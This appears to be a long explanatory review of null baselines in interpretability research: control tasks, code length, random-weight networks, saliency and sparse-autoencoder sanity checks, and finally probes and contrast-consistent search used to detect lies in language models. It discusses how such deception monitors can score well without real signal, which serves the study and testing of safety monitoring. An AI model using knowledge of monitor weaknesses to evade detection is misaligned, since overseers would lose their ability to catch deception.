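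Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also raised selectivity, because a general rule needs fewer examples than a long list of exceptions. On heads, however, using less data greatly lowered accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked at some strengths, but there was no obvious way to choose one.

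Dropout was the most popular method of restraining probes at the time, but it did little to restrain those with hidden layers. It switches off random parts of the input or network during training, and researchers use it to reduce the gap between training and test accuracy. Memorising word types barely creates such a gap, because the same words appear in the test set. A team can therefore follow good practice against overfitting and still have a probe that relies on memorised words.

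The control task also complicated a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that probes do better on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second, and took this as a sign that the first represents parts of speech better. With a linear probe, Hewitt and Liang also got higher accuracy on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so it may just make words easier to recognise. The reversal is less clear for predicting syntactic heads. The probe with a hidden layer was more selective on the second layer, but the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first (6.7 against 6.2), although the paper's text describes the pattern as consistent across all probes.

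### Is learning the task different from finding the answer?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction on which control tasks rest. They define the purpose of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits that the activations *R* provide about a label *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

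Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's expected loss, measured in bits, is never smaller than it, so *H*(*T*) minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. By the same reasoning, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations containing the answer.

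The mathematics is right, but it makes the question nearly trivial, as Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out. Processing a sentence cannot add information, so activations contain no more information about grammar than the sentence does, and no less if no two sentences produce the same activations. A perfect probe would give the same result for every model that preserves its input, trained or not. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from such a probe, not about the model. They urge researchers to study how *easily* a probe can extract information, but they don't define ease.

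Most users of probes wanted to measure ease of extraction. If a very good reader could spot a lie from the transcript alone, a very good probe could spot it from the activations of any model that preserves the transcript. A safety team wants to know whether the target model has already done some of the processing needed to spot the lie. The objection therefore holds against reading selectivity as an amount of information, but it does not show that a monitor should use the largest available probe.

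Pimentel and colleagues also offer their own null, the *control function*. It leaves the labels alone and degrades the activations. For words, the function replaces each activation vector with a fixed vector for the word type, which discards the context. The *gain* is the information lost in this way:

*G* = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = *H*(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

They estimated it for the language model BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the one that did best on validation data. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given an off-the-shelf vector for the word and to 0.23 given BERT's activations, a gain of 0.16. Only five of the eleven languages showed any gain. In Turkish the estimate was −0.13 bits, although a true gain cannot be negative. The simple word vectors were evidently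 easier for the probes to learn from, so the estimates reflected ease of extraction as well as information.

Their remaining complaints are about the control task itself. It removes ambiguity by making a word like "love" always a noun or always a verb. The best possible solution to it is a look-up table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. They also ask why anyone should penalise memorisation, when knowing a language involves so much of it.

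The loss of ambiguity is a weakness because it can make the control easier than the real task, and a negative selectivity such as −0.7 is then hard to interpret. Whether the complaint about memorisation holds depends on the subject. A probe that has memorised that "the" is a determiner has learned some English grammar, but a lie detector that has memorised that the character in scenario 17 always lies has only learned a fact about one dataset and will be useless elsewhere.

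### What the subtraction measures

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between the probe and the activations with the same mathematics. A probe's expected loss equals

*H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + KL,

where KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The loss can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe is good at using them. These are different causes, so Hewitt and Liang were entitled to separate them.

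Zhu and Rudzicz then express selectivity as a difference in loss and show that it recovers the mutual information if the KL divergence between the true label distribution and the probe's predictions is the same on both tasks. Nobody can check that condition, because neither divergence is computable. They also argue that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent, a conclusion Belinkov repeats. However, their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's task they are not, because the activations reveal the word and the word determines the label. A perfect probe that had memorised the whole random list would make no mistakes on the control task, so its selectivity could not be above zero. Selectivity is positive only because real probes are imperfect and learn an arbitrary list less accurately than grammar.

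The experimental support is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz used both criteria to rank probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings in three languages. The rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlate about as weakly.

A selectivity of 26 points therefore means only that one particular probe, trained on a given amount of data, is 26 points more accurate on the real labels than on random ones. Selectivity is useful for choosing between two probes that do equally well on the real task. It doesn't measure what a model represents on a fixed scale, because the score also depends on the probe and the amount of data.

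*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), a later paper that Liang also worked on, avoids comparing two separate tasks. It measures what the activations add to a baseline such as the identity of the word. The probe already receives the baseline information, so it gains nothing by recovering it from the activations. With word identity accounted for, parts of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested. This fits the suspicion that easy access to the word may have inflated the score for ELMo's first layer.

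### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov keep the control task but replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the *online code*, she sends a small first batch without a model, using log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits per label, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that batch. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch, which takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits for a label to which the probe gave probability *p*. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until she has sent all the labels.

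With two labels, "lie" and "truth", the first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If the probe then gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on each of the next 100 statements, those labels take only about 15 bits. The total is short if the probe can learn a rule from a few examples, but not if it has to memorise an arbitrary list of words, because the label for each new word takes a full bit when the word first appears.

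The second method, the *variational code*, counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights as well as its errors. It removes unneeded units during training, so it also shows how large a probe the task requires. Voita and Titov applied both methods to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using a probe with two hidden layers. Sending the 950,000 training labels without a model would take about 5,200 kilobits.

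| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / control (%) | Variational code: real / control (kilobits) | Online code: real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, no context | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First contextual | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second contextual | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels needed over 60% more bits to encode. Across ten probe sizes at this layer, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight cases, while the code was shorter for the real task in all ten. At the first contextual layer, the variational method reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Code length ranked the two contextual layers in the same order under every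 random seed, whereas accuracy sometimes reversed the order.

This criticism of accuracy is right. Code length captures the effort that selectivity was meant to measure, and Voita and Titov did not need to tune the probe to measure it. But code length still depends on the type of probe and the data, and it doesn't show which property the probe has found. If the lies in a dataset are mostly about medicine, a rule based on topic will also give a short code.

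In a review written after most of this exchange, Belinkov concludes that probing can support relative claims, such as that one representation makes a property easier to extract than another does, but that absolute claims about a representation's quality are much harder to support. Belinkov recommends control tasks for properties of words but finds it less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. For those, Belinkov points to a *control dataset*, developed earlier with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy. They trained models on data in which every example had the same value of a property, so the property was no help with the models' task. Probes could still sometimes predict the property from the models' activations.

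Control tasks are still part of the standard advice, and Barez and colleagues put them first in their list of standards for probing research. But they define them only as giving random labels to inputs, and leave out the requirement that each type keep the same label. Anyone who follows this definition literally will simply shuffle the labels, get held-out accuracy near chance and report a selectivity that is too high.

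Recent results with such controls are mixed. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could read a model's task from its activations. When the task was to name an object's colour, a probe on one Llama model had the right word among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, but the control probe did so 88.2% of the time. The control matched or beat the real probe in all six models tested. The answers included only about eight colours, so a probe can list them all in its top ten without using the input. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), by contrast, probes that tracked whether a running count was odd or even were right at least 99.97% of the time, while control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

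### From words to scenarios

In safety data, the equivalent of a word type is whatever recurs in both training and test examples. A dataset of lies may contain many variants of one scenario template, or many statements by the same named person, persona or model under the same system prompt. A probe that recognises such a group of examples can apply the label that the group usually had in training.

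Suppose a team builds 1,000 statements from 40 scenarios, 25 from each, and splits them at random into training and test sets. For the control task, it tosses a coin for each scenario to label all 25 statements "lie" or "truth". Almost every scenario will appear in both sets, so a probe could score close to 100% by memorising each scenario's label. Say the probe reaches 92% on these labels and 95% on the real ones.

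Whether the 92% control accuracy is a problem depends on how the real labels are distributed within each scenario. If every scenario contains as many lies as truths, memorising scenarios gives only about 50% accuracy on the real task, and the 92% is harmless. If nine in ten statements in each scenario share a label, memorising scenarios gives about 90%, which could account for most of the 95% real-task accuracy. The coin-toss control shows that the probe could memorise scenarios, but not how much this would help on the real task.

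*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on probes trained on activations from successive positions in a model's written reasoning. The probes predicted whether copying an activation into another run of the model would succeed. Earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control gave every position a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words. A second control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes outperformed this second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, so they were picking up something besides position.

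The team with 40 scenarios could likewise shuffle the "lie" and "truth" labels within each scenario. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how often each scenario contains lies, so its accuracy would be near 50% in the balanced dataset and near 90% in the lopsided one.

Neither control works if one persona produces all the lies and another all the truths. With two groups, there are only four ways to assign fixed labels: the real labelling, its reverse, and two that give everything the same label. Shuffling within a persona changes nothing, because all its statements already share a label, but the control score then equals the real score, which at least reveals the problem. The remedy is to collect lies and truths from the same persona. The same goes for any two properties that always coincide in the training data, such as the true answer and the expected answer in Jayabahu's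 experiment.

A team can also prevent this kind of memorisation instead of measuring it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, trained its probe on one set of words and tested it on words outside that set. For lie detection, the equivalent is to hold out whole scenarios or personas. The control task is then unnecessary, because no test group is seen in training, so *s* is zero and the ceiling drops to chance for a probe of any size. However, holding out scenarios does not remove clues that the scenarios share, such as a tendency for lies to be longer.

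### Adding a classifier for surface differences

The best way to deal with shared clues may be to measure how well a probe can do with them alone. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) does this for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. The idea is to train a probe to separate suspect questions from reference questions that the model has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the model may recognise the suspect questions. But the text of the two sets may also differ, and the probe will use any difference it can detect.

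Braun therefore requires two controls. The first repeats the analysis with random labels. Because the labels are drawn separately for each question, this is a plain shuffle and mainly catches errors in the procedure. The second is the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences. Its inputs are the average of the question's word vectors before the model processes them, short strings of characters, simple statistics such as length, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model gives to the text.

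On WikiMIA, a popular test set that compares older Wikipedia text with newer text, the surface classifier alone was about 86% accurate. A high probe score on that dataset is therefore no evidence that a model remembers anything. On two parts of the Pile, a large public training corpus, the surface classifier could not tell training text from held-out text, with accuracies between 49% and 52%.

Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's can falsely indicate contamination. Braun tested this on simulated activations with no contamination, using a threshold meant to give false alarms 5% of the time. Adding surface features, as an analyst might do to be thorough, raised the false-alarm rate from 3% with 96 features to 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. A larger set of features is harder to learn from limited data, so the surface classifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and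 the subtraction removed less.

Braun's alternative measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. It gives the layers weights that sum to zero, so any baseline that is constant across layers cancels out. Surface differences can become easier or harder for the probe to detect in deeper layers, so the method also splits the reference questions into two groups whose text differs, measures the same pattern between them, and subtracts it from the original result. No question in either group is suspect, so that pattern should come from the text alone.

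On simulated data this kept false alarms near the intended rate. Braun then tried it on models with 1.4 billion parameters whose makers had inserted benchmark questions into the training data, 7 or 50 times each. One of four comparisons looked significant (*p* = 0.0075), and it was for the lower number of repetitions. When Braun re-estimated the baseline with different random splits, the estimates varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the null distribution. Allowing for that variation raised the *p*-value to 0.0745, and none of the four comparisons showed contamination. A null score is an estimate with its own error, so a team that subtracts one should measure it several times and include the spread in the final result's uncertainty.

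## Randomised networks: running the analysis where there is nothing to find

Unlike shuffled labels and control tasks, the *random-model baseline* removes what the target model learned in training. A team takes a network of the same design with random weights and retrains the probe on its activations, keeping the texts, labels and analysis the same. If the lie probe still gets 85% of held-out statements right, that score does not require a trained target, because the random network has never learned anything about lying.

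A probe can score above chance on a randomised network because random weights scramble a text without erasing it. Each word enters the network as a vector, and multiplying two different vectors by the same random matrix almost always gives two different results. With enough labelled examples, a probe can learn to recognise the scrambled words.

### Untrained language encoders

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested which kind of training teaches a network the most grammar. They trained LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, to predict words, translate, predict neighbouring sentences or reproduce their input. For comparison, they included LSTMs with random weights. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted either a word's part of speech or its *supertag*, one of 1,327 finer labels that describe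 how the word combines with its neighbours.

| Accuracy (%) | Part of speech, all probe data | Part of speech, 1% of data | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained network | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |
| Untrained network | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Always guessing the word's most common tag | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

With all the data, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the best trained network on parts of speech and within about 8 on supertags. It beat every network trained to reproduce its input. With a hundredth of the data, it fell below the simple rule in the bottom row, while the best trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech.

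Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising combinations of neighbouring words. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single activation vector, and the untrained networks did better at this than any of the trained ones. The trained networks' advantage on grammar therefore can't come from retaining more information about neighbouring words.

Earlier researchers had found that the first layer of translation models worked better than the second for identifying parts of speech. The untrained networks showed the same pattern (93.8% for the first layer and 90.3% for the second), so the difference may come from the design of LSTMs rather than from anything they learn.

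### Saliency maps that ignore the weights

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind is the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*, where *S* is the classifier's score for a category and *x* is the image. It measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this and several more elaborate methods by randomising image classifiers step by step, from the layer nearest the output back to the input, and redrawing the maps after each step. The largest network took 17 steps.

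Gradient maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. Someone looking for a fault in a classifier would learn nothing from a map that does not depend on the classifier's weights.

Some methods gave mixed results. When a method multiplies the gradient by the image itself, the outline of a bird remains visible after many layers have been randomised, because black pixels have a value of zero and make the product zero whatever the gradient. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also changes little, but the signs become unrelated to the original ones almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency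 maps. A map can therefore look convincing to the eye without reflecting what the model has learned.

In a second test, they trained classifiers on shuffled labels to more than 95% training accuracy and compared the resulting maps with the originals. This shuffle changes what the target model learns, whereas shuffling labels in a permutation test of a probe changes only what the probe learns.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of weight randomisation depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a good map of a trained classifier and a poor map of a random one may both highlight that object. The paper uses images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and classifiers that have to attend to only one of them. On these images, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass. Failure on the original test therefore depends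 on the images as well as the method, and other images may make it easier for the same method to show a difference between trained and random networks.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers who study language models have a similar problem with *sparse autoencoders*, which are meant to split activations into understandable parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation vector *x* as a weighted sum of learned directions,

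*x* ≈ *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>*m*</sub>*d*<sub>*m*</sub>,

where *m* is much larger than the number of components of *x*, but nearly all the weights *z* are zero for any given word. The hope is that each weight, called a latent, responds to one concept. There are far too many latents to inspect by hand, so a language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active, and the AUROC of its predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

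In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on random versions of the same models. They made the random versions in three ways: using Pythia's weights from before training, replacing every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in its matrix, and replacing all weights except the trained word vectors with such noise. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder.

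In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores, especially among the larger models. The scores fell to about chance only in a further control, where the trained model received fresh noise in place of each word's vector. Good scores therefore require the network to process each word consistently, which a random network also does.

The latents themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how a latent's activity spreads over different words with the entropy

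*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*<sub>*t*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the share of the activity that falls on word *t*. A latent that responds to a single word has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models and tended to stay low in random ones, whose latents mostly responded to one or a few words. One latent in a random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". (The description called these nouns for people or entities with authority over something.) Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions. Averaging the scores hid this difference.

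Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve sparse structure already present in language. If *x* = *Dz* + noise, with *z* mostly zeros, then multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise, which has the same form. In small simulations, they also find evidence that random networks can make their input sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the evaluator instead of the target. It kept the trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and fully or partly fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe had to identify a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts with latents.

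The close match on editing, though, holds only for the mildest restriction, which let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Under that restriction, a direction that starts out perpendicular to a feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, which leaves plenty of room to learn. With directions completely fixed, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The probing result is more damaging, because completely fixed directions matched the normal autoencoder (0.70 each) at one level of sparsity. The probe uses the best of 73,728 latents, and some of them will line up with almost any concept by chance.

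Korznikov and colleagues also ran what amounts to a positive control on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well without finding most of the features the data were built from.

### Finding an algorithm in random weights

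*Causal abstraction* is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers change the network's internal state and check that the output changes as it should if the network runs that algorithm. Such experiments might seem safer than methods that only observe the network.

The text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, and answers with the other name. Researchers can replace the part of the network's activations that holds this record with the same part from a sentence where the giver was named first. The network should then answer "Kristi". The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

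To find the part that holds the record, researchers train an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that turns the activations *h* into new coordinates φ(*h*). They swap some coordinates, convert the result back with φ<sup>−1</sup>, and let the network continue. Training adjusts φ until the swaps work as often as possible, so φ is an evaluator with its own capacity. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

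*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some state leading to each possible output. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated φ can compute from them what the algorithm would have recorded. After a swap, it can map to an internal state that leads to the desired answer, so in effect φ runs the algorithm. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

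The theorem does not cover random networks, because they do not solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues tested them. They used a reversible neural network as φ and measured accuracy on held-out data. On the task with the two names, accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights. φ also fitted the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million weights, which never learn the task. On a different task, with a true-or-false answer, accuracy on a small random network exceeded 80%. However, one algorithm for that second task stayed at about 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to φ having too little capacity.

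Linear maps did separate trained from random networks. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, their accuracy rose with the model's own and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. An eight-layer φ was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. A team could therefore insist on linear maps, but it would then miss anything a model stores non-linearly, and there is good evidence that models store some concepts that way. This is the same tradeoff as in the older dispute over how large probes should be, which intervening on the network has not settled.

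### Comparing a probe with a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects failures of this kind and proposes a common test for them. Its demonstration uses BERT with random weights and 300 texts from IMDb film reviews. For each layer, it averages the activations over each text, finds the directions along which the averages vary most, and correlates each direction with whether the review is positive. Some of the correlations have *p* < 0.05, and a simple probe predicts sentiment better than chance. The paper points out that correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon in the scanner. It regards high probe scores on random networks as the harder problem.

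The proposed test works like a permutation test, with new random weights taking the place of shuffled labels. The paper runs it with 100 random networks on three kinds of probe:

- For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. At the usual threshold of 0.05, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one.
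- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing.
- For the latitude and longitude of named places, the random networks kept the trained word vectors of a small Pythia model and randomised everything after them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to 38%, and by the final layers the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random networks.

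The 25 standard deviations are measured against the spread among random networks, which can be tiny, so even a small improvement can equal many standard deviations. The paper describes the trained layers' improvement as slight. On sentiment, failing to beat the null does not show that BERT has learned nothing about it. A positive control, such as a BERT model fine-tuned to classify reviews, would show whether a probe trained on 1,000 reviews could have detected the difference.

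The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail. *Estimation error* means that the result depends on the sample, the random seed, or an uncorrected search. *Misspecification* means that no explanation of the permitted kind fits well, as when a team looks for a linear direction but the model stores the property in some other form. *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. A *mismatch* means that the measure doesn't support the claim, as when a team shows that a probe can read a property from the activations but reports that the model computes it. Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and tests on random networks can reveal many mismatches.

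Neither does much to address non-identifiability, which the paper considers the deeper problem. In its example, a system copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, into two places, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Setting *B* to zero leaves the output unchanged, so *A* appears to explain the behaviour. But setting *A* to zero instead also leaves the output unchanged, so *B* appears to explain it too. Both explanations fit perfectly, and both could easily outscore a random network. Another experiment can separate them. If *A* is forced to 1 while *X* is 0, the output is 1, which someone who believed that only *B* mattered would not predict.

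### Randomising less

Replacing all the weights removes everything the model learned, including much that is unrelated to the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore lists several milder nulls, which rule out different explanations.

| Null | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | The text and the network's design | The result needs no training at all |
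| Randomise everything after the word vectors | Also what the model learned about single words | The trained word vectors are enough |
| Randomise one block of layers | Everything learned elsewhere in the network | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
| Rotate the activations at random | All distances and angles between activations | Any choice of axes would have given the same result |
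| Use a partly trained checkpoint | What the model learned early in training | The result appears before the ability it is supposed to explain |

Randomly rotating the activations is useless for checking an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same score, even with the usual penalty on large weights. Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because it mixes the neurons together. It also suits experiments in which later layers have to use the activations, since those layers were trained on the original axes.

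Checkpoints are the most demanding option when a model gains an ability at a known point in training. The larger Pythia model began to solve the two-names task at around step 3,000. If a method finds the algorithm at step 1,000, it has found something other than the model's way of solving the task, even if the method passes a comparison with random weights.

### What a high baseline means, and why beating it is easy

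A researcher whose probe scores well on a random network can object, often correctly, that nothing is wrong with the probe, because the activations contain the words and the property can be read from the words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information is in the word vectors and random layers preserve it. Heap and colleagues likewise allow that an autoencoder on a random transformer may accurately describe the little that the transformer does.

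As with Pimentel and colleagues' perfect probe, the objection supports only the claim that a layer contains information about lying, not the claim that the model has worked out which statements are lies. If a probe works just as well on a network with random weights, a classifier that reads the transcript might do so too, and it could serve as a monitor without access to the model's activations. Guided backpropagation on the original images differs because its map did not depend on the weights at all, even though its users wanted to learn about them.

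Beating a random network is easy, partly because random layers can damage the input. In the geography experiment, random layers made location harder to read than it was in the original word vectors. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks did worse than a table of each word's most common tag when the probe had little training data. A trained model could beat such networks just by keeping the input intact. The comparison also depends on how the weights are randomised. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, noise matched to the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's own starting weights did. A team should therefore also run a surface classifier like Braun's, which does not depend on random layers.

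Training also changes far more than the property under study. A trained model represents topic, tone and grammar in forms that a probe can use more easily than anything in a random network. A probe that detects medical topics instead of lies may therefore do much better on the trained model than on a random one, and pass the test. To catch this, evaluators need a null that keeps the trained model and removes only the connection with lying, such as scoring random directions in the model's activations or testing the detector on questions unrelated to honesty.

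## Deception detectors: random directions, unrelated questions and clean models

A linear lie detector is essentially a direction *w* in the target model's activations. Drawing *w* at random produces a detector that has learned nothing, while the target model keeps everything it learned in training. Since 2023, researchers have tried this null on several detectors. They have also built detectors from questions unrelated to deception, and run them on models without the hidden behaviour.

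### Finding a direction with contrast pairs

To find a useful direction, researchers usually start from *contrast pairs*, two texts that differ in the property of interest and as little else as possible. The simplest method averages the activation vectors for each group of texts and subtracts one average from the other. Another method trains a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, to tell the two groups apart. Both methods need someone to label the texts, which is a problem when checking a model's answers to questions that people can't answer.

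In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a three-step method that trains without labels.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the target model's activations at the end of each.
2. Subtract the average activation vector of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
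3. Train a linear probe to turn the two vectors into *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub>, the probabilities that each text is true.

Training minimises the average over all questions of

*L* = (*p*<sub>yes</sub> + *p*<sub>no</sub> − 1)² + min(*p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

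The trained probe answers "yes" when the average of *p*<sub>yes</sub> and 1 − *p*<sub>no</sub> is above 0.5. The loss cannot show whether the answers are reversed, because a probe that gets every question wrong can be just as consistent as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues therefore scored the test-set answers both as given and reversed, and reported the higher accuracy.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers before the prompts. This lowered the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS therefore seemed able to detect what a model represents as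 true even when its answers are wrong.

### Untrained probes with 75% accuracy

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) measured the accuracy of CCS probes left at their random starting values. These probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Burns and colleagues had not tested random probes.

The free choice of sign explains only a little of this. Someone who guesses on 100 balanced questions gets 50 right on average, but if the scorer may reverse all the answers, 46 right becomes 54 right. The expected score is then 50 plus the average distance from 50, which is

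50 × (100 choose 50) / 2<sup>100</sup> ≈ 4,

or 54% in all. Most of the test sets that Burns and colleagues used had about 400 questions, and there the same choice lifts guessing only to 52%. A permutation test would also give a null of about this size, so it would find an untrained probe's 75% highly significant.

The other 20 points or so must come from the activations. A CCS probe's answer depends only on which side of zero *w* · (*h*<sub>yes</sub> − *h*<sub>no</sub>) falls. Suppose that these difference vectors form two clusters, one for questions whose answer is "yes" and one for "no", and let *f* be the share of their total variance that lies between the clusters. If each cluster is roughly normal and spreads over many dimensions, a random direction with a free choice of sign has an average accuracy of

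1/2 + arcsin(√*f*) / π.

This is 53% when *f* is 1%, 60% when it is 10%, and 75% when it is 50%, regardless of the number of dimensions. In this simplified picture, random probes reach 75% because the right answer accounts for about half of the variation in the vectors. We can learn a lot from such a score about how prominent the distinction is in the target's activations, but nothing about the training method.

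In a second experiment, Roger trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each probe's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that CCS had picked one of many truth-like directions, and that it might be hard to find the one that corresponds to a model's beliefs, if there is one.

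A CCS author replied beneath the post, agreeing that future work should use random probes as a baseline. But the author pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. The author's main question about the perpendicular directions was whether the probes gave different answers. If two clusters are far apart in a space with many dimensions, many boundaries at different angles will separate them. In an example from the same discussion, all the positive points lie at (1, 1, …, 1) and all the negative ones at (−1, −1, …, −1). Every coordinate is then a perfect classifier, and every coordinate is perpendicular to the others.

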